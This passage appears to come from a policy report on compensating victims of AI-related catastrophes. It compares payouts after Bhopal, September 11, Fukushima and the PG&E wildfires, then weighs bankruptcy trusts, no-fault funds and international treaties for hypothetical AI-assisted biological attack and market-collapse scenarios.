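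The great advantage of reputation over a lawsuit is that it needs no plaintiff. Most investors in the market collapse would have no claim, and nobody can recover damages for a near miss, but either event could drive away a developer's customers. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 only a month after the breach at Hugging Face, too soon for any court to have awarded damages. Its motives may have been mixed, but concern for its reputation is an obvious possible motive.

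Lawsuits can also reveal facts that damage a firm's reputation. Ramakrishnan cites research on car recalls which found that plaintiffs' lawyers sometimes uncovered the defects before regulators acted. This gives some support to the scholars who prefer a negligence standard because it makes plaintiffs investigate.

But a company's reputation, like its other assets, has a limited value. Suppose a disaster would destroy a developer's $250 billion in assets and a further $750 billion in expected future profits. The developer then has $1 trillion at stake, four times what a court could collect. That is ample reason to fear a $20 billion attack. It is only a tenth of the loss from a million deaths, however, and the developer may expect to lose less than $1 trillion if it releases open weights and nobody can prove which model the attacker used.

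## Could victims be paid? How past disasters were compensated

Liability will not prevent every disaster, and the victims of those that happen will need money. Victims of the four past disasters in this table received very different amounts, after very different delays, from different payers.

| | Bhopal gas leak (1984) | September 11 attacks (2001) | Fukushima meltdowns (2011) | PG&E wildfires (2015–2018) |
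| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who paid | Union Carbide, then the Indian government | American taxpayers | The plant's operator, with money from the state | The power company PG&E, through a bankruptcy trust |
| Amount paid or awarded | $470 million from the company and 8.9 billion rupees from the government | $7.0 billion by 2004 and $16.9 billion since 2011 | 11.7 trillion yen (roughly $80 billion), including 3.8 trillion for decontamination | $14.0 billion |
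| Successful claimants | About 574,000 | 5,560 by 2004 and more than 71,000 since 2011 | About 1.37 million in one round alone | About 66,000 |
| Start | Payments after eight years | Claims after three months | Claims after five months | First proportional payments more than two years after the last fire |
| End | Still paying in 2024 | Funded until 2090 | Still paying | October 2026 |

### Bhopal: a settlement based on the wrong numbers

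On the night of December 2, 1984, toxic gas escaped from a chemical plant in the Indian city of Bhopal. The plant belonged to an Indian company in which Union Carbide, an American corporation, held 50.9 percent of the shares. A judge in New York dismissed the first lawsuits in June 1986, partly because the witnesses and evidence were in India. India's government, which had taken over the right to sue for the victims, then asked a court in Bhopal for about $3.3 billion. In February 1989 the government accepted $470 million, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Union of India v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2023).

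The Indian government had a weak bargaining position because Union Carbide's assets in India were worth only about 1 billion rupees, or roughly $65 million. To collect more than that, it would have needed American courts to enforce a judgment. Union Carbide could have argued in those courts that India's liability rule, which is even stricter than American strict liability, violated due process.

The victims needed money urgently, so the Supreme Court approved the settlement using rough estimates of how many people the gas had killed or injured. It assumed 3,000 deaths and 50,000 minor injuries. By 2010 officials had counted 5,295 deaths and about 528,000 minor injuries. They had also recognised far fewer permanent disabilities than the Court had assumed, perhaps because they classified injuries differently.

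But much of the delay had nothing to do with a shortage of money. Union Carbide paid on time, yet the government did not start paying individual claims until November 1992, according to the Department of Chemicals and Petrochemicals' *Bhopal Gas Leak Disaster*. By 2004 about 15 billion rupees had built up at India's central bank because of interest and a fall in the rupee against the dollar. That was enough to pay every successful claimant the same amount again, and the Supreme Court ordered the government to do so. The average claimant received about 27,000 rupees in each of the two rounds, the second of which began about 20 years after the leak.

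Even the families of the dead received little. Figures in *Compensation to Bhopal Gas Victims* (2010), an answer to the Lok Sabha, India's lower house of parliament, imply a first payment of about 103,000 rupees per death, or roughly $3,500 in the early 1990s. That was less than half of what the Court had assumed.

In 2010 the government used public money to raise the total for each death to 1 million rupees. It also asked the Supreme Court to make Union Carbide pay more. The Court refused in 2023, because only fraud could reopen the settlement and the government had not alleged any, according to LiveLaw's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy*. The Court also noted that the government had never bought the required medical insurance for people who might fall ill later.

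### September 11: a fund that ignored fault

Congress acted much faster after the September 11 attacks. Within eleven days it had limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover and created a fund for the injured and the families of the dead. It set no limit on the fund's total payments, and families could choose between the fund and a lawsuit. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran the fund, had 120 days to decide each claim. He could not consider who was at fault, and he had to deduct life insurance and similar payments from each award.

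Feinberg, Biros and colleagues write in *Final Report* that the fund compensated 97 percent of the families who might otherwise have sued. It took 33 months to distribute $7.05 billion for 2,880 deaths and 2,680 injuries. The average award for a death was more than $2 million.

Awards depended partly on the victim's income. Feinberg later concluded that Congress should have paid every victim the same amount, but Sebok (2004), in *The Post-September 11 Compensation of Different Victim Groups*, thought equal awards would probably have made the fund much less successful. The families of high earners would have had more reason to sue, and the fund depended on persuading them not to.

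The original fund closed before many people became ill from the dust and fumes at the sites. Congress reopened it in 2011, and by the end of 2025 the reopened fund had awarded more than twice as much as the original, according to the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). It still gets about 900 new claims a month. More people have died from related illnesses than died on the day of the attacks. Claimants must prove that they were near one of the sites, which becomes harder as employers lose records and memories fade.

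### Fukushima: unlimited liability with the state's money

Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable without proof of negligence and does not cap that liability. After the Fukushima meltdowns of March 2011, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, could not have paid its victims and stayed in business. Two months later the government agreed to finance the payments and left TEPCO's liability unlimited, according to Claims Journal (2011). Other power companies would have to contribute every year, although they had not caused the accident.

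By July 31, 2026, TEPCO had paid 11.74 trillion yen in compensation and expected the total to reach 13.76 trillion, according to its progress report, *福島復興本社における賠償・環境再生・復興推進等に関する取り組み状況* (2026). Almost all of the money came from the state or a state-backed corporation. TEPCO received 11.55 trillion yen in grants from the corporation and 189 billion yen under a government indemnity contract (TEPCO 2026).

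The power companies are supposed to repay the state over several decades, presumably with money from their customers. RNA News, citing Japan's Board of Audit, reports that about 8 trillion of the 13.5 trillion yen in government bonds issued for TEPCO had not been repaid, and that repayment could take up to 42 more years.

The state has provided this money even though courts have held that it is not liable to the victims. In September 2026 a court in Osaka ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to 103 plaintiffs, regardless of whether the company had been negligent. The court did not hold the government liable, because the accident might well have happened even if regulators had used their powers (Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026)).

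TEPCO opened its main claims process for individuals in August 2011, but people could not claim for houses and land until March 2013. It added another round of compensation in 2023, after the government revised its guidelines. By May 2026, about 1.37 million of the 1.48 million eligible people had received this additional compensation or were about to, according to TEPCO's *中間指針第五次追補等を踏まえた追加賠償の対応状況* (2026).

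Fukushima's victims could also claim for losses that American negligence law would usually exclude. TEPCO has agreed to pay 2.16 trillion yen to businesses that lost customers who feared radiation or could not ship their products, compared with 1.34 trillion yen to individuals for mental suffering.

### How a mass-injury bankruptcy works

If no government stepped in, an American developer that couldn't pay its victims would probably file for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it settles its debts. The filing immediately halts almost all lawsuits against the company, so the first plaintiffs to win can't take everything. The court then sets a deadline for filing claims. It can't hold tens of thousands of injury trials, so a judge may estimate the total value of the claims, though the company and the victims often agree on a total first.

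The creditors vote on a plan, and if the judge approves it, the company pays the agreed amount into a trust and leaves bankruptcy. After that, the victims can usually collect only from the trust, which values each claim and pays everyone the same percentage of that value.

PG&E, a California power company, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 after its equipment was blamed for several deadly wildfires. It promised the fire victims $13.5 billion, half in cash and half in its own shares, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Fire Victim Trust to issue new round of payments*. The court approved the plan in June 2020.

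Funding the trust with shares was risky for victims. The trust held about 478 million shares, and the price had to reach about $14 for the trust to be worth $13.5 billion, according to United Policyholders' *After years of deadly fires, PG&E again vows to do better*. At the time the price was around $10, which left the trust about $2 billion short. The price later recovered, and the trust raised more than $14 billion in all. But the fire victims had carried a risk that insurers and local governments avoided, since PG&E paid those groups entirely in cash, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

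The trust made its first proportional payments in March 2021 (Insurance Journal, 2021), giving each claimant 30 percent of the value of their claim (United Policyholders, *Fire Victim Trust to Begin Making First Pro Rata Payments*). A trust has to start low because it can't easily recover money from people it has overpaid. With $13.5 billion, this trust could have paid 30 percent even if the claims had totaled $45 billion.

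Approved claims came to $19.57 billion, according to the Fire Victim Trust (2026). The trust also took over some of PG&E's legal claims and settled with former directors, the consultancy McKinsey and tree-trimming contractors. It made its last payment on October 14, 2026, bringing the total to 71.25 percent of what it said victims were owed. People who lost their homes in the 2015 fire had waited eleven years for that final payment.

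An AI developer's victims could recover less than PG&E's did. PG&E's business survived because its customers can't easily switch to another power company, but an AI developer's customers can leave within days of a catastrophe. If that had happened to PG&E and made its shares worthless, the $6.75 billion in cash would have covered only 34 percent of the claims.

Victims who fall ill late are also hard to compensate. In asbestos bankruptcies, American law requires certain trusts to keep enough money for people who have not yet become ill. American law has no such rule specifically for AI, though a court could approve a plan that reserved money in the same way.

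A bankruptcy plan also can't easily protect a developer's wealthy investors or executives from lawsuits. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a plan that would have shielded the family behind the painkiller OxyContin from lawsuits, even by claimants who hadn't consented. The ruling leaves victims free to sue such people, but it also gives those people less reason to contribute to the trust.

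### Tran's layered compensation scheme

A no-fault fund would pay victims without requiring them to prove negligence at trial or collect from a bankrupt defendant. Tran (2026) looks for models in four kinds of existing arrangement in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*.

| Arrangement | What it does | Difficulty for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COVAX vaccine-injury scheme | Compensates people in poorer countries for rare vaccine injuries without proof of fault | Vaccines are a public good, but private companies develop most AI for profit |
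| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Coordinates governments' response to financial crises | Rival governments may refuse to cooperate |
| Price-Anderson Act | Combines private insurance, an industry pool and government help after a reactor accident | Lawmakers must define an "AI incident" |
| Paris and Vienna nuclear conventions | Make the reactor's operator liable to victims in other member countries | Many companies may have contributed to the harm |

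Tran concludes that AI will probably need a combination of strict liability, a shared compensation fund, rules that direct claims to one responsible company, and agreements between countries to share the largest losses. Tran doesn't design an institution or say how much money it would need.

The IMF is a poor model for compensation because it lends to governments and doesn't pay the people who lost money. It might help a country survive the market collapse without compensating any pensioners for their losses. Tran groups it with the vaccine scheme because both handle a crisis through one institution.

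Tran also worries that public money would let AI companies keep their profits while taxpayers covered their losses, and finds public backing easier to justify where the government takes part in a risky AI project or benefits directly from it. These concerns are a good reason to charge developers but a weak reason to leave victims unpaid, because the families in the biological attack would need help just as much if the government had no connection with the model.

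#### When victims live abroad

As Bhopal shows, victims can struggle to get compensation when the company's money is in another country. If the biological attack happened in India and the model's developer was American, the families might face the same problem. An American judge could dismiss their case on the ground that it belonged in an Indian court, and they might collect little from an Indian judgment unless the developer had assets in India or an American court agreed to enforce it.

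To prevent this, the nuclear conventions generally send all claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened, and member countries agree to recognise those courts' judgments. The Paris Convention and its supplement also provide at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from that country's government and €300 million from the member governments together. The total of €1.5 billion would cover less than a tenth of the $20 billion claim in the biological attack.

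A reactor accident also has an obvious location, whereas an AI-assisted attack might involve a model trained in California, an attacker in Germany and victims in Brazil. A treaty that sent every claim to the victims' country would be convenient for them but could make developers answer to courts all over the world. If claims went to the developer's country instead, American courts would hear most of those against the leading American companies.

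Not every country would join an AI treaty. Tran notes that the Paris and Vienna systems operated separately until the late 1980s, so when an accident happened in a member of one, victims in a member of the other did not automatically receive compensation. China, which has a large nuclear industry, belongs to neither. A treaty without China or the United States would leave out most of the leading AI developers. Cautious countries might also object to paying for disasters caused by reckless ones.

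### What would trigger payment, and who would pay in?

A fund that pays only for harm caused by AI would have some of the same problems as a lawsuit. If the biological attacker used an open-weight model and destroyed his computer, the families might not be able to prove that AI was involved. They would get nothing, while families whose attacker left his computer intact would be paid.

The September 11 fund avoided this by basing eligibility on whether someone had been physically hurt at one of the sites. A fund for biological attacks could similarly pay anyone who tested positive for the pathogen, whether or not the attacker had used AI. AI developers could then reasonably object to financing the whole fund. The government could pay every victim first, then charge developers only for attacks that investigators traced to their models.

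How the fund raises its money also determines whether developers have a reason to be careful. Suppose five developers finance a fund that replaces lawsuits, and one of them can take a precaution that costs $30 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm. The table shows how much the precaution would save that developer.

| Source of the fund's money | Expected saving to the developer |
| --- | --- |
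| Taxpayers | Nothing |
| A fixed percentage of each developer's revenue | Nothing |
| Equal shares of whatever the fund pays out | $20 million |
| Contributions based on each developer's risk | $100 million, if the fund can measure the risk |
| Repayment by the developer responsible | $100 million, if investigators can identify it and it can pay |

The developer would take the precaution only under the last two arrangements. If n developers share the cost equally, each saves only 1/n of the cost of the harm it prevents, so a larger pool weakens deterrence further.

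Contributions based on risk are best in theory. They would resemble the premiums in Trout's compulsory insurance plan, and the fund would need the same access and expertise as an insurer. Officials could start with rough categories based on independent tests, charging more for models that give useful help with weapons and less for those with strong safeguards.

Repayment doesn't require measuring risk in advance, but it deters only developers that could repay. Making executives pay can also be hard, as it was after Fukushima. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen. A higher court overturned the order in June 2025, finding that they could not reasonably have predicted such a large tsunami.

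A taxpayer fund can still make sense if something other than liability makes companies careful. After September 11, the federal government took over passenger screening and required stronger cockpit doors, so airline security didn't depend on the threat of lawsuits. American AI developers do not yet face comparable rules.

### The biological attack and the market collapse

After the biological attack, a developer with $250 billion could pay the families' $20 billion claim itself if they won. A developer with $1 billion could pay at most 5 cents on the dollar, and less after other creditors took their share. A public fund that paid $2 million per death, about the September 11 average, would need $4 billion for the 2,000 deaths. It would also need money for survivors with lasting illnesses. Judging by the reopened September 11 fund, payments to survivors could eventually exceed those for the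 deaths.

Such a fund would be affordable, but Congress would have to choose to create it, and it created no comparable fund after the Oklahoma City bombing. A law passed before the first AI disaster could guarantee that a fund would exist and set the eligibility rules before anyone knew who the victims would be.

If the attack killed a million people, only the government could realistically pay. At $2 million per death, the fund would need $2 trillion, more than a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. If Congress committed only $24 billion, as it has so far for September 11 victims, each family would receive $24,000.

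Restaurants and other businesses that closed during the outbreak would need a separate rule, since the September 11 fund covered only physical harm. Fukushima shows that a country can compensate businesses for lost income if it is willing to pay. The Japanese government's guidelines specified which kinds of loss counted, so each business didn't have to argue in court that its kind of loss qualified.

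Victims of the market collapse would be much harder to compensate. The losses would come to several hundred billion dollars, and most investors would have no claim against anyone. Five developers could not finance a fund of that size without risking bankruptcy. The fund would also have difficulty deciding who had lost money. An investor who bought a share for $50, watched it rise to $100 and sold it for $70 during the crash made a $20 profit, but may feel that the agents cost her $30.

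Compensating her would also encourage investors to take more risk, because the public would cover their losses while they kept their gains. Governments therefore usually protect particular people and institutions instead of reimbursing everyone. In the United States, federal insurance covers bank deposits up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. A separate scheme replaces customers' missing cash and shares when a brokerage fails, but doesn't cover losses from falling prices.

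Exchanges can sometimes reverse the losses instead by cancelling trades. After the flash crash of 2010, they cancelled trades at prices more than 60 percent above or below those just before the crash. This is quick and costs taxpayers nothing, but it works only when prices are obviously mistaken and people have not yet acted on the trades. In a collapse that lasted a week, sellers would already have used the money to repay loans or buy something else.

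The state would therefore be almost the only payer after the market collapse, and most of what it paid would probably go to keeping banks open and supporting people who had lost their jobs. It could later charge large financial firms and AI developers for some of the cost, as Japan charges its power companies. A pensioner whose savings were in shares would probably have to wait for prices to recover.
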